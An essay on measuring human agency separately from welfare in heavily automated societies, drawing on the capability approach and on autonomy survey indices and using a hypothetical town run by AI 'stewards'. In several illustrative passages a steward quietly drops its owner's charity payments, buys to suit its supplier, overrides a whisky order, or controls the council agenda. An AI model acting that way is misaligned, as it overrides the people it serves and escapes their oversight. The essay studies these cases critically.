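# Measuring human agency separately from human welfare in heavily automated societies

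## What agency and welfare are, and how automation can separate them

Agency is the ability of a person or group to set goals they value and to shape events in line with those goals. Welfare, also called well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The two often go together. Someone who wants good food, a warm house and a doctor's appointment usually has to choose them, pay for them and complain when they go wrong, so a comfortable life is rough evidence that the person has some say in it. There have always been exceptions, such as a pampered child or a patient in a good hospital.

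Automation can make it normal for a person's welfare to rise while her agency falls. A machine with a long record of its owner's tastes can fill her fridge, pay her heating bill and book her doctor's appointments without asking her. She may end up healthier and more cheerful than when she did all this herself, but decide much less. Delegation is handing over a decision or the work of carrying it out, and people often delegate to make time for something they care about more. Disempowerment is a loss of agency, whether or not the person notices or minds it. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of agency that is separate from the measure of welfare. Most of the vocabulary for building such a measure comes from an older debate, about poverty.

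### Functionings and capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they can do and be, rather than by what they own or how pleased they feel. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, called the living conditions a person achieves "functionings" and her ability to achieve them "capabilities". Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, describe a functioning as a capability that someone has realised. Being well nourished, travelling, voting and caring for a child are all functionings, to take some examples from Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. The capability corresponding to travelling is the real opportunity to travel. A woman who has stayed at home all year may have that capability or lack it, and we can't tell which from her travel record alone.

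Having a resource does not guarantee the capability to use it. A bicycle gives almost no mobility to someone who never learned to ride. Similarly, an off switch for an AI assistant gives control only to people who know the switch exists and can cope without the assistant. A person's capabilities also depend on other people's choices. Robeyns, following the economist Kaushik Basu, describes a family with enough money to send only one child to university. The youngest has that opportunity only if no older sibling has already taken it.

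Sen uses two examples to argue that opportunities can matter even when people end up with what they would have chosen anyway. In the first, two people are starving to the same degree, one because of poverty and the other because of a religious fast. A nutritionist would record the same functioning for both, but only the person who is fasting has a choice. In the second, Sen chooses A from four ways of living, A, B, C and D. Later B, C and D disappear, and he still has A. He thought it "not absurd" to say that his standard of living has dropped a little, although he also held that the life a person actually leads deserves special weight. One way to record the drop is to describe the functioning in more detail, so that choosing A when B is available counts as a different achievement from having A when there is no alternative.

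### Well-being against agency, achievement against freedom

Opportunities to live well concern a person's own benefit, but people want other things too. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen therefore viewed people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, "neither of which can subsume the other". Within each, he distinguished what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Following Sen, Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, defines agency freedom as what someone is free to do and achieve in pursuit of whatever goals or values she thinks important. Agency achievement means attaining those goals.

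The four categories are easiest to see in one life. Take a baker who wants her town to keep its library.

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | She eats well and sleeps eight hours a night (functionings). | She could afford a week by the sea, though this year she would rather stay at home (capabilities). |
| **Agency** | She campaigns for the library, and it stays open. | She can campaign, and the council would have to act on a majority vote, whether or not she takes part. |

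Suppose the library stays open because a stranger leaves it money. The baker gets what she wanted, but she did nothing to bring it about. Whether this counts towards her agency depends on the kind of agency. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) distinguishes direct control, where people operate the procedure themselves, from effective power, where things turn out as people would have chosen because they would have chosen it. The bequest would involve neither if the baker's wishes had no influence on it.

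Sen also held that agency concerns only goals that people value and have reason to value, so somebody has to examine the goals. Alkire points out that a concept that excludes evil aims is no use for studying oppression or theft. Robeyns defines functionings and capabilities neutrally, so that the ability to commit murder is a capability with negative value. The choice of definition can change a measurement. If an AI assistant refuses to help a man defraud his neighbour, someone who follows Sen strictly records no loss of agency, while someone who uses a neutral definition records a loss and judges it to be good.

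Exercising agency can lower a person's welfare. Alkire gives the example of a volunteer who works late into the evening at a homeless shelter, which advances a goal the volunteer cares about but also causes tiredness and anxiety. Sen gives a more extreme case, in which someone wins a fight for a cause but dies as a result. This can be a great achievement of agency, but it is plainly not one of personal well-being. Sen said such acts are done from commitment, and distinguished them from helping someone whose misery makes the helper miserable too, because relieving that misery can leave the helper better off.

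Alkire quotes the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States and campaigned against it. Learning to read awakened his desire for freedom, and the thought of freedom was then always there "to torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". A measure of his contentment would have fallen in those months, even though he was gaining the means to change his life.

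Agency and welfare are still related. Sen expected that, for most people, success in the goals they care about would affect their well-being, and the shelter volunteer may well go home exhausted and satisfied. Because the effect can run in either direction, a change in one measure is poor evidence about the other.

Giri argues in *Rethinking Human Well-Being* that treating well-being as distinct from agency does not help Sen's larger project of redefining human development as a quest for freedom. That may be right about an ideal of development, in which living well and acting well would belong together, but it is a weaker objection to measuring the two separately. Separate figures would show whether well-being and agency rise together, and would also show any divergence, which a single combined figure could not show.

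Hicks points to another of Sen's distinctions that fits automation closely, between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, who is acted upon, possibly for their own benefit. Someone whose machines look after her perfectly may be a patient in this sense. She may instead be an agent who set the machines to work and could stop them tomorrow. Her days would look much the same to an observer in either case.

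### What welfare consists in

Welfare is no easier to define than agency. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry reviews the main arguments about each. The choice of theory determines how much agency a welfare measure already includes.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, agency can cause welfare but is never part of it. Mending one's own bicycle may bring pride and filling in one's own tax form may bring irritation, but only these feelings count toward welfare. Critics reply with cases such as Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience she likes without the events really happening.

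On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so agency counts toward her welfare when she wants it. A man who wants to manage his own savings is worse off once a machine manages them, however good the returns, while a neighbour who never cared about this loses nothing. The theory has trouble with people who have seen few alternatives. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who may stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, though he might have been better off leaving. Many desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. That is a reasonable solution in philosophy, but survey researchers can only ask people about the desires they have.

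Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and autonomy, "the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself", can be another. If autonomy is on the list, losing control of one's life lowers one's welfare by definition, and a separate measure of agency would count that loss a second time.

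When a welfare score includes autonomy, a reader who weighs it against a separate agency score counts any loss of autonomy twice. In an invented example, a researcher scores a woman's health, friendships and autonomy from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores. Before the woman gets an AI assistant, they are 7, 7 and 8, which makes 22. Afterwards they are 9, 9 and 3, which makes 21, so the researcher reports that welfare fell by one point. If the researcher also reports that agency fell from 8 to 3, the same five-point loss is in both figures. Taking autonomy out of the welfare score counts each change once, with welfare rising from 14 to 18 and agency falling from 8 to 3.

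Measuring agency separately from welfare requires stipulating, before collecting data, that welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it, with agency left out. This removes agency from any list of the goods that make up welfare. It also excludes Sen's refined functionings, which describe what a person does partly by the choices she had, and any desire for control itself. The effects of agency on how people feel still count as welfare. If losing control of her money makes someone miserable, her misery belongs in the welfare figure because it is a separate fact from the loss of control.

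Philosophers who count autonomy as part of welfare may rightly object that 18 covers only part of the woman's welfare, and whoever publishes such a figure should say that it is partial. Partial figures are still useful. Sen wrote, "When we hear of variety, we need not invariably reach for our aggregator." He argued that if people in some country are better fed but worse housed, that is informative even when nobody can say whether they are better off overall.

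Many welfare surveys ask about life satisfaction and do not closely follow any of the three theories. In one method that Robeyns describes, respondents rate their own life on a scale from 0, the worst possible life they can imagine, to 10, the best. Other researchers ask people about their mood at random moments of the day. Sen accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only valuable thing. His example was a poor, ill and overworked man whom religion or propaganda has taught to be content. He thought that people without much hope often adjust their desires to what they can get. A wish or feeling of contentment that has adjusted in this way is usually called an adaptive preference.

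### A town with AI stewards

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults. Each has an AI steward that pays bills, manages savings, does the shopping and makes medical appointments. Another steward draws up the agenda for the town council, whose human members vote on whatever is on it. A survey team asks all 1,000 adults to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average is 8.5.

This is good news, and nothing described so far shows that anyone has lost anything. Some residents may have gladly handed over the shopping and spent the time singing in a choir. But the survey team would have got the same 8.5 from several quite different towns.

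In one town, any resident can take back control of their shopping or savings with a day's notice. In another, the shops and the bank deal only with stewards, and the clinic has closed its telephone line. If the first town turned into the second overnight and nobody tried to change anything that week, the survey team would have no reason to expect a lower average, because everyone still has A, as in Sen's case of A, B, C and D. A third town, between these two, has one staffed bank counter left, which any one of the 1,000 residents could go back to using, but not all of them.

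The survey team would not learn from satisfaction scores whether the stewards would decide differently if residents wanted something else. Two households may be equally happy with their groceries. One steward changes the order when the family's wishes change, while the other buys what suits the supplier, which so far happens to be food the family likes.

Goals unrelated to a resident's own comfort are also easy to overlook. Suppose a woman used to give a tenth of her income to famine relief, but her steward, set up to protect her finances, has let the payments lapse without telling her. Her savings look healthy and she rates her life at 9. Her welfare may not have suffered, but she is no longer contributing to famine relief, which was one of her goals.

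The scores also don't show how the residents came to be content. An 8.5 from people who remember running their own affairs and prefer the new arrangement is different evidence from an 8.5 from people who, like the orphan in the monastery, have never seen another way of living. The average can hide discontent that the survey recorded. If 900 residents answer 9 and 100 answer 4, the mean is still 8.5, and the 100 might be the people who tried and failed to dismiss their stewards.

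The council is the hardest part to assess with a household survey. Its members may debate carefully and vote freely on every item, yet never vote on whether the town should keep the stewards, because that item has not reached the agenda. Agenda control is the power to decide which options reach the people who choose, and its shift from people to machines is one form of what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment. This can happen without any resident feeling worse. To detect it, someone would have to compare the proposals residents sent in with the ones the council saw.

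## Choosing which kind of agency to measure

A survey team that has recorded an average satisfaction of 8.5 in the town with AI stewards must decide what to count before it can measure agency there. Many researchers use proxies, which are things they expect to bring agency, such as literacy, land or membership of organisations. The number of homes with an off switch for the steward would also be a proxy. Alkire objects with an example of two people who own the same land and tools. One hopes to farm until she dies, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city but stays for his ageing parents. A count of land and tools would give them the same agency score. Literacy and income also serve as measures of poverty, so a researcher who uses them to measure agency as well can't study how agency and poverty affect each other.

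### Alkire's four distinctions

Measuring agency directly involves four choices. One is between a single overall figure and separate figures for different areas of life. The "Ladder of Power" question asks respondents to place themselves on one of ten steps, from completely powerless people at the bottom to people with a lot of power and rights at the top. The question is quick to answer, but one respondent may be thinking of her husband and another of the coming election. One person's power may also differ between areas. A woman may have full authority as a wife and mother while social convention keeps her out of paid work. A resident who argues with her steward about cheese every day but has not seen her pension account for six years would also be hard to place on the ladder. Alkire reports that the evidence casts doubt on the idea that power in one area spreads to others, so she prefers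 separate figures unless the data show that power in different areas rises and falls together.

Another choice is between direct control and effective power. Alkire found that most instruments measure only the first. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, interviewers ask whether a woman, her partner, both of them or someone else usually makes decisions about her earnings, her health care or her visits to relatives. In the town, most answers would be "the steward", and scores would be very low even in homes where the steward does exactly what the family wants. Alkire recommends a follow-up question from Alsop and Heinsohn: "if you wished to make decisions with respect to X, could you?" This separates people who would rather not decide from people who have no say, but it doesn't establish whether the steward is doing what they want.

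The psychologist Albert Bandura's work comes closer to effective power. He used "proxy agency" to mean getting people with expertise or influence to act for you, and "collective agency" to mean what people can achieve only together. Collective agency isn't the sum of individual abilities, because talented people may work badly as a group. Alkire accepts that effective power is harder to measure, since a researcher has to predict what other people would do.

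Measures also differ in whether they include goals beyond the respondent's own circle. In 2008 Alkire found that every existing measure was about the respondent, her family, her community or her political unit, and that none covered goals such as saving a rainforest or caring for orphans elsewhere. The woman whose steward let her payments to famine relief lapse could therefore get the top score on all of them.

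The last choice is about whose values define success. Alkire uses "autonomy" for being able to act on what one values oneself, and "ability" for being able to act on what others presume one has reason to value. Someone who can vote, but does so because a militia forces her to, has ability without autonomy. Autonomy is hard to interpret because people's values may have adapted to a lack of alternatives. Researchers in Kerala, India, wondered how far this explained why most women in their study deeply valued their household duties. Alkire therefore wants both kinds of data. In the town, an ability measure would show that nobody can telephone the clinic, and an autonomy measure would show which residents mind.

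### When a delegated act is still the person's own

Automation reduces direct control almost by definition, so the measured level of agency depends heavily on whether delegated acts count. Sen describes an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know the patient would refuse it, although they think withholding it lowers the chances of recovery. The patient's wishes determine what the doctors do, even though the patient takes no action.

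Pettit (2001) explains in *Capability and Freedom* that this is more than luck only if a person's preference comes true because it is that person's preference. This gives the first condition, responsiveness, meaning that the outcome would change if the person's wishes changed. The condition has to hold whatever the person wishes, since otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. The steward that buys what suits the supplier fails this condition, because it would keep buying ham even if its family became vegetarian.

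A tester can check responsiveness by changing a wish and watching what happens, but the result depends on which wish they change. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near reasons, such as an intention to brake now, from distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly and still ignore its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a steward might switch brands of milk on request while steadily spending more than a frugal owner would like, and a tester who changed only the milk request would miss the overspending.

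A person's wishes can influence an arrangement even when nobody asks about them. In what Pettit calls virtual control, she leaves the arrangement alone because it suits her, and would change it if it stopped suiting her. This works only if she would notice that it no longer suited her, so the second condition is that the person understands enough to object. A resident needs to be able to tell when a result differs from what she wanted, and to know how to complain, but she doesn't need to know how the steward's software works.

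A final yes or no is weak evidence of such understanding. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the last word on whether to use an AI's product "does not by itself establish control over the action it implements". Asking for approval more often may not help either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them without much thought, and can end up with only nominal authority.

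Virtual control also requires that the person can change the arrangement, so the third condition is that she can withdraw the delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a right to let a machine use one's online accounts. Under that definition, the user can revoke the permission, the machine acts as her representative without replacing her as account holder, and it may do only what she has authorised and could do herself. If she cannot revoke the permission, the arrangement "begins to resemble account transfer". The formal right is not enough in a town where the clinic deals only with stewards, because a resident who dismisses hers also loses her doctor.

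Testers have to check responsiveness separately because the other two conditions, understanding and withdrawal, produce it only sometimes. A resident who notices the wrong groceries can switch to another steward, but switching doesn't help if every steward on offer buys from the same supplier.

The sensible test for a single decision is whether the person understood it and could have refused when making it. Requiring that she also be able to withdraw it later can seem too strict. The unconscious patient can't revoke anything, and Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, points out that some people choose sterilisation, giving up a future option in return for others. Both decisions still seem to be the person's own. An open-ended delegation is different because it keeps producing decisions that the person has never considered, so she needs to be able to end it at any time while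 it runs.

### Does agency require constant activity?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen had an "athletic" picture of people, in which they benefit only from what they actively achieve. Begon explains that Cohen agreed with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, beyond the pleasure they give. But Cohen thought goods can also benefit people without any effort on their part. Food nourishes a baby, and an adult may owe her health to living where there is no malaria. Cohen called this wider category "midfare" and complained that Sen "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". If he was right, a measure based on Sen's ideas would give a lower score to a retired man who lets his steward run the house while he sits in the sun.

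Sen answered that he never intended any athleticism. He argued that police who prevent street crime serve his liberty, even though they exercise the control. Pettit generalizes this reply, arguing that freedom requires a person's preference to be decisive and that active choice is only one way to make it decisive. The police example meets this requirement because citizens generally want safe streets and would force the police to change if they stopped providing them. It would not meet it if the police kept order for their own reasons and nobody could influence them. On this account, the retired man keeps his agency as long as the steward answers to him.

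In contrast, Begon defends the athletic ideal as a goal for public policy. Begon accepts that people benefit from things they had no part in achieving, but argues that governments should still give them control, out of respect for them as agents. When a policy unavoidably affects everyone, as eradicating malaria does, the affected group should decide together.

Pettit's reply seems to me to answer the charge of athleticism, and Begon's division of labour is useful to anyone keeping separate figures for welfare and agency. Residents' better health after the malaria has gone counts towards welfare, and their say in the decision counts towards agency. Cohen's objection concerned well-being, so it has much less force against an agency score that nobody presents as a measure of well-being.

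### The benevolent steward

Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on giving his poor subjects food centres, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment at the best hospitals abroad. He doesn't mind whether they use any of it, so each subject's preference is decisive either way. But this lasts only as long as the ruler's goodwill. Pettit denies that the subjects are free, for much the same reason as with the prisoner. If dependence on favour didn't matter, people could free themselves by learning to flatter their masters.

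Now suppose that a company runs the town's stewards. They follow every wish, explain what they have done and hand back control on request, so all three conditions hold today. But the company could end all this with its next update and would owe the residents nothing. On Pettit's view, the residents are therefore still unfree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes his demand that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence to themselves.

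Sen disagreed with Pettit, using three versions of a case that Qizilbash describes in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. In the first, a disabled woman has no help and can't leave her house. In the second, reliable volunteers help her go out whenever she likes. In the third, well-paid servants who must obey her do the same. Sen held that she is free to move around in both cases where she has help. Pettit's view classes her as unfree when she relies on volunteers, just as when she has no help, which hides a large difference between the two situations. Qizilbash suggests that if depending on goodwill undermines her self-respect, Sen's approach could distinguish volunteers from servants by taking self-respect into account.

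Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines to avoid ethical worries about employing them. But Begon sides with Pettit on policy, because people can't securely plan a life around help that may stop, and shouldn't have to ingratiate themselves to keep it. De Wispelaere and Casassas's *A Life of One's Own* applies the same idea of freedom to disabled people's relations with other individuals and with the state.

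A researcher can measure agency without settling what "freedom" means. She can report how closely outcomes follow people's wishes and, separately, who could end that and how easily. The woman with volunteers would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. A diary of her outings might look the same whether volunteers or servants helped her, so the evidence about dependence has to come from contracts, laws and technical permissions.

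One possible objection is that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue this and add that algorithms can reduce human discretion. But they also accept that bank officials who use an algorithm to grant loans must be under citizens' influence. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) likewise holds that, where an AI's alignment is coercive, the main coercer is whoever set its constraints. The stewards therefore need to find out who can change those constraints.

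The problem is harder when machines are far more capable than their overseers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on Pettit's view to argue that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who couldn't effectively contest its decisions. He compares such a governor with a central bank, whose reasoning may be obscure but whose leaders answer to legislators who can replace them. These checks work separately because outsiders can judge the bank's performance, and they would weaken together if outsiders couldn't. Understanding and withdrawal are linked in the same way, since a resident who can't tell a good steward from a bad one has little basis for deciding when to dismiss hers.

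A benevolent steward may also overrule its owner. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing. Responsiveness fails if a steward cancels its owner's whisky order, even if this improves the owner's health, unless the owner asked for the restriction in advance.

### Definitions of human control over AI

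Researchers who write about control over AI often have another purpose, to make sure that someone is responsible for what a machine does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), written in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design or operation who understands the system and can properly bear moral responsibility for it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with the engineer's idea of control as a causal link between operator and machine. This is close to the distinction between effective power and direct control.

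Several later accounts focus on how people can exercise such control in practice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control, especially when the system works too fast for anyone to supervise. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI decide low-risk routine matters alone, but requires that human choices "truly shape the ultimate outcome". Baum and colleagues want people to exercise much of their control in advance, by writing down rules, values and when the AI must check with a person. People would then inspect what the AI did and revise the instructions. In their view, this arguably fits Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

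*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's goals instead. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already assured, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. They may also keep control without directly controlling the AI. The definition applies to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole.

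For measurement, the definitions differ mainly in whose control counts. Engineers at the steward company might satisfy both tracking and tracing while the residents had no influence. The definition from Chin and colleagues is closer to agency because it lets a researcher name the residents as the people whose goals matter. It is still unclear whether a resident is in control when her house stays warm without anyone asking. She may be if she uses the steward to pursue her own goal, but she is not if the heating would come on whatever she wanted. The conditions for delegation help tell these cases apart.

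### Matching the definition to the purpose

In care, it is often useful to distinguish decisional autonomy (deciding what is to be done) from executional autonomy (doing it oneself). Product designers need a finer breakdown. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake. National statisticians need categories they can compare across people and years, while analysts of long-run risk need to know whether people would keep control if somebody's goodwill changed.

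| Purpose | Definition of agency | Evidence to collect in the town |
|---|---|---|
| **Care** | Deciding what help to have, with the power to refuse or change it | Whether a resident who can't shop alone can change the order and replace the steward |
| **Product design** | Responsiveness, understanding and withdrawal for each task, with execution separate from authority | What happens when users change a wish, spot an error or take a task back |
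| **National statistics** | Effective power in each area of life, including goals for others, alongside direct control | Residents' answers about who decides and whether they could, with tests on a sample of stewards |
| **Long-run risk** | The residents' joint ability to set and reach goals without depending on anyone's favour | Whether the council could end the stewards' contract and still keep food, money and medical care available |

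An invented example shows how much these definitions can differ. If 50 of the 1,000 residents still do their own shopping, direct control over shopping is 5%. The survey team asks 200 households with stewards to adopt a new lasting wish, such as eating less meat, and 180 find that their orders change to match, so responsiveness is 90%. When the same households change how cautiously they want to invest, only 60 stewards respond, or 30%.

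A product designer would make few changes to the shopping steward and fix the one that manages savings. A statistician would publish 90% and 30% separately, because their average of 60% describes neither area. A care assessor would check whether the 20 households whose food orders stayed the same include people who can't shop for themselves. An analyst of long-run risk would read the company's contract. If the company can stop taking residents' instructions at a month's notice, and the town has no other way to buy food, she would rate residents' control over shopping as insecure despite the 90%.

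## Asking people how much control they have

The survey team can collect some of this evidence by asking residents. Only a resident can explain why she handed her shopping over to her steward and whether she wanted to. Her answers are less reliable about what the steward would do if her wishes changed, or what the company's contract allows. A questionnaire therefore works best when it asks about things people can know about their own lives.

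### Single questions and short lists

The best-known single question comes from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 "how much freedom of choice and control you feel you have" over the way their lives turn out. Gallup World Poll interviewers ask people whether they are satisfied with "your freedom to choose what you do with your life". A resident who has little freedom and doesn't mind could honestly say she is satisfied, so her answer partly measures her contentment. The World Values Survey wording separates agency from welfare better, but it combines choice and control in one question. Someone whose steward offers her forty cheeses but can't be dismissed has plenty of choice and little control, and she might answer 9 or 2 depending on which she has in mind.

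In *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale*, D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024) object that a single question can't distinguish the different dimensions of agency. They also describe cross-country research by Welzel and Inglehart, who found that as people's opportunities grow, they value freedom more and agency has more influence on their life satisfaction. If so, a statistician can't use a fixed formula to estimate agency from satisfaction, because the relation between them changes as a society gets richer.

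Ibrahim and Alkire (2007), in *Agency and Empowerment*, proposed a short list of questions that could be added to household surveys anywhere. They chose indicators that mattered to poor people, that researchers had already tested and that allowed comparisons between countries.

| Form of agency | What interviewers ask about |
|---|---|
| **Control** ("power over") | How much control the respondent has over personal decisions |
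| **Choice** ("power to") | Who makes household decisions, and why the respondent acts as she does in each area of life |
| **Change** ("power from within") | Whether she wants to change things in her own life, and which things |
| **Community** ("power with") | Whether people can change things together where they live |

A survey team in the town would need the community questions most, because residents could answer all the others favorably even if the council never voted on the stewards. In one version, used in Bangladesh, respondents say whether someone like them "can generally change things in the community where you live", choosing from five answers that range from "No, not at all" to "Yes, very easily".

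### Questions about each area of life

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index uses longer questionnaires. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) publishes the index, which dates from 2012, and has since added a shorter version and one for development projects. Interviewers question men and women in the same households (IFPRI, *Pro WEAI Guide*, 2023). In the project version, a woman counts as empowered if she does well enough on at least 8 of 10 indicators (IFPRI, *WEAI Glossary*, 2025).

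Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Autonomy*, analysed how 5,500 households in rural Bangladesh answered the pilot version. Interviewers covered 13 areas of life, including crops, paid work, illness, religion and family planning. In each area they recorded whether the respondent made decisions or felt she could if she wanted to, and how satisfied she was with her decisions. They also asked why she acted as she did.

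They asked for reasons only from people who took part in decisions in that area, so 5,168 women answered about minor household spending but only 1,525 about protection from violence. The same rule would be a serious mistake in the town, because if 50 of the 1,000 residents still do their own shopping, the survey team would hear only those 50 residents' reasons.

A survey in Chad offers a way round this, with separate questions for people who did not have a job, did not make large purchases or did not belong to a group (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2016, *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*). A survey could likewise ask residents who don't shop why they leave it to a steward. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire advise some care with such questions. Scores for not doing something were lower in every group they examined, and people may never have consciously decided on the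 situation they were asked to explain. They recommend extra interviews to find out how respondents understand the questions.

### Calculating the Relative Autonomy Index

The Relative Autonomy Index is based on the reasons people give for their actions. It draws on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which holds that how much an action is a person's own depends on what motivates it. The index uses three kinds of reason. External reasons are rewards, punishments and the force of circumstances. Introjected reasons are about avoiding blame or winning other people's approval. Autonomous reasons reflect the person's own values or interests.

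An interviewer picks one area of life and asks how true each kind of reason is, from 1 for "never true" to 4 for "always true". The score is the sum of the external answer times −2, the introjected answer times −1 and the autonomous answer times +3. Vaz and colleagues used these weights in Chad, and the Bangladesh researchers used them too. EMERGE, a collection of empowerment measures at the University of California, San Diego, also lists them. Scores run from −9 to +9, and a positive score means a person's reasons are mostly her own.

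Suppose three residents let a steward manage their savings. Ines uses one because the bank charges a heavy fee to anyone who doesn't. Tomas finds money dull and would rather garden. Ruth would also have to pay the fee if she had no steward, but she thinks having one suits her as well.

| Resident | External (× −2) | Introjected (× −1) | Autonomous (× +3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | 4 → −8 | 2 → −2 | 2 → +6 | **−4** |
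| **Tomas** | 1 → −2 | 1 → −1 | 4 → +12 | **+9** |
| **Ruth** | 4 → −8 | 2 → −2 | 4 → +12 | **+2** |

None of the three has any direct control over their savings, so a survey about who decides would give them the same score. The index separates them by how willingly they gave up that control, but it doesn't measure how well the delegation works. Tomas would still score +9 if his steward had quietly put his money into a fund he would hate.

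The weights come from the theory, which holds that external pressure is further from a person's own values than the wish for approval is. The evidence for treating the two differently is mixed. In Bangladesh, the answers did fall into three groups. In Chad, people answered the questions about external pressure and approval so similarly that the researchers merged them and used weights of −3 and +3. The new scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the old ones in every area (the maximum is 1), so the exact weights made little difference there.

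A bigger problem is that the external question combines rewards and punishments. In Chad, answers about getting "a reward or a benefit" often correlated with the autonomous reasons, and the researchers dropped that item from several areas. Among women in Bangladesh, external reasons for farming and paid work correlated more closely with autonomous reasons than with introjected ones. Vaz and colleagues suggest separating economic necessity from social pressure. A survey in the town would need to do this, since many people use a steward because it saves them money. If Tomas answered 4 to the external question for that reason, his score would fall from 9 to 3 even though nobody had pressured him.

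The index has one large advantage for measuring agency separately from welfare. In Chad, researchers found no significant positive link between people's scores in any area and their overall satisfaction with life. Women with more autonomy in household activities or group membership even tended to be less satisfied. The scores therefore contain information that a satisfaction survey would miss, although this is weak evidence that they measure agency correctly. Scores were also unrelated to where people placed themselves on a ladder of power.

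Most of this evidence comes from poor villages, while people in a heavily automated society may be well off. *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta, 2026) adapts the index for middle-class women in Delhi. Their situation is closer to the town's, where the main uncertainty is how much say people have once their needs are met.

### What wealth and schooling fail to show

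Assets can be a misleading measure of agency. Alkire gives the example of two farmers who own the same land, although only one of them wants to farm. In the Bangladesh survey, education and income were both only weakly correlated with the Relative Autonomy Index. The correlation with education was never above 0.08 in any area. The correlation with income, measured by household spending, averaged 0.16 among men and 0.07 among women. Squaring these averages shows that, assuming a straight-line relation, income accounts for under 3% of the variation in the index among men and about 0.5% among women.

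Tinonin's *Constructing validity for capabilities-related indicators* found that women in a village in Uttar Pradesh, India, who ranked high on resources tended to rank lower on empowerment. The study sampled only 136 women, all from households with a young child, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

Researchers have nonetheless used many stand-ins for agency. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Measuring Women's Empowerment* (2021), Ushma Upadhyay said that 60 articles on empowerment and fertility had used 120 different ones. She pointed out that education can be a poor measure where girls who go to school risk extreme violence, as Malala Yousafzai did. Two girls with the same years of schooling may have faced very different obstacles.

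Asking who makes decisions isn't a reliable substitute either, though it sounds much more direct. *When Does Decision-Making Reflect Agency?* (Arugay, Donald and colleagues, 2024) found that in the rural Philippines, being the decision-maker was only weakly related to the autonomy index for women and not related at all for men. In Bangladesh, even answers about whether people decide, or could if they wished, had correlations with the index of about 0.1 or less.

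These low figures don't show which measure is wrong. A woman may be able to make her own health care decisions and still do what her relatives expect, or she may be unable to make them and have no wish to. The survey team should ask both questions and report the answers separately. Assets and income would be almost useless as measures in the town anyway, because every resident has a steward, a full fridge and a growing savings account, and would therefore score high.

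### Reducing thirty questions to nine

D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn wanted a general measure of agency short enough to put in any survey. They used answers from 4,032 people in the 2004–06 round of Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a national study of adults, and from 2,732 of the same people in 2013–14. They picked 30 questions from the study's questionnaires that matched or resembled ones in earlier research on agency.

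They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Researchers interpret each group, called a factor, as a sign of something its questions have in common. In each round, they dropped questions that weren't linked strongly enough to a factor in both sets of data. This cut the list from 30 questions to 20, 17, 13, 11 and finally 9.

The nine questions that remained form the General Personal Agency Scale. Applying the rule strictly had removed every question about achieving one's goals, so the researchers returned to the list of 13, relaxed their thresholds and used it to build the General Human Agency Indicators, which have versions with 13, 11 and 9 questions. The shortest version has three questions on whether people feel in control, three on how they cope with daily life and three on whether they achieve what they set out to do.

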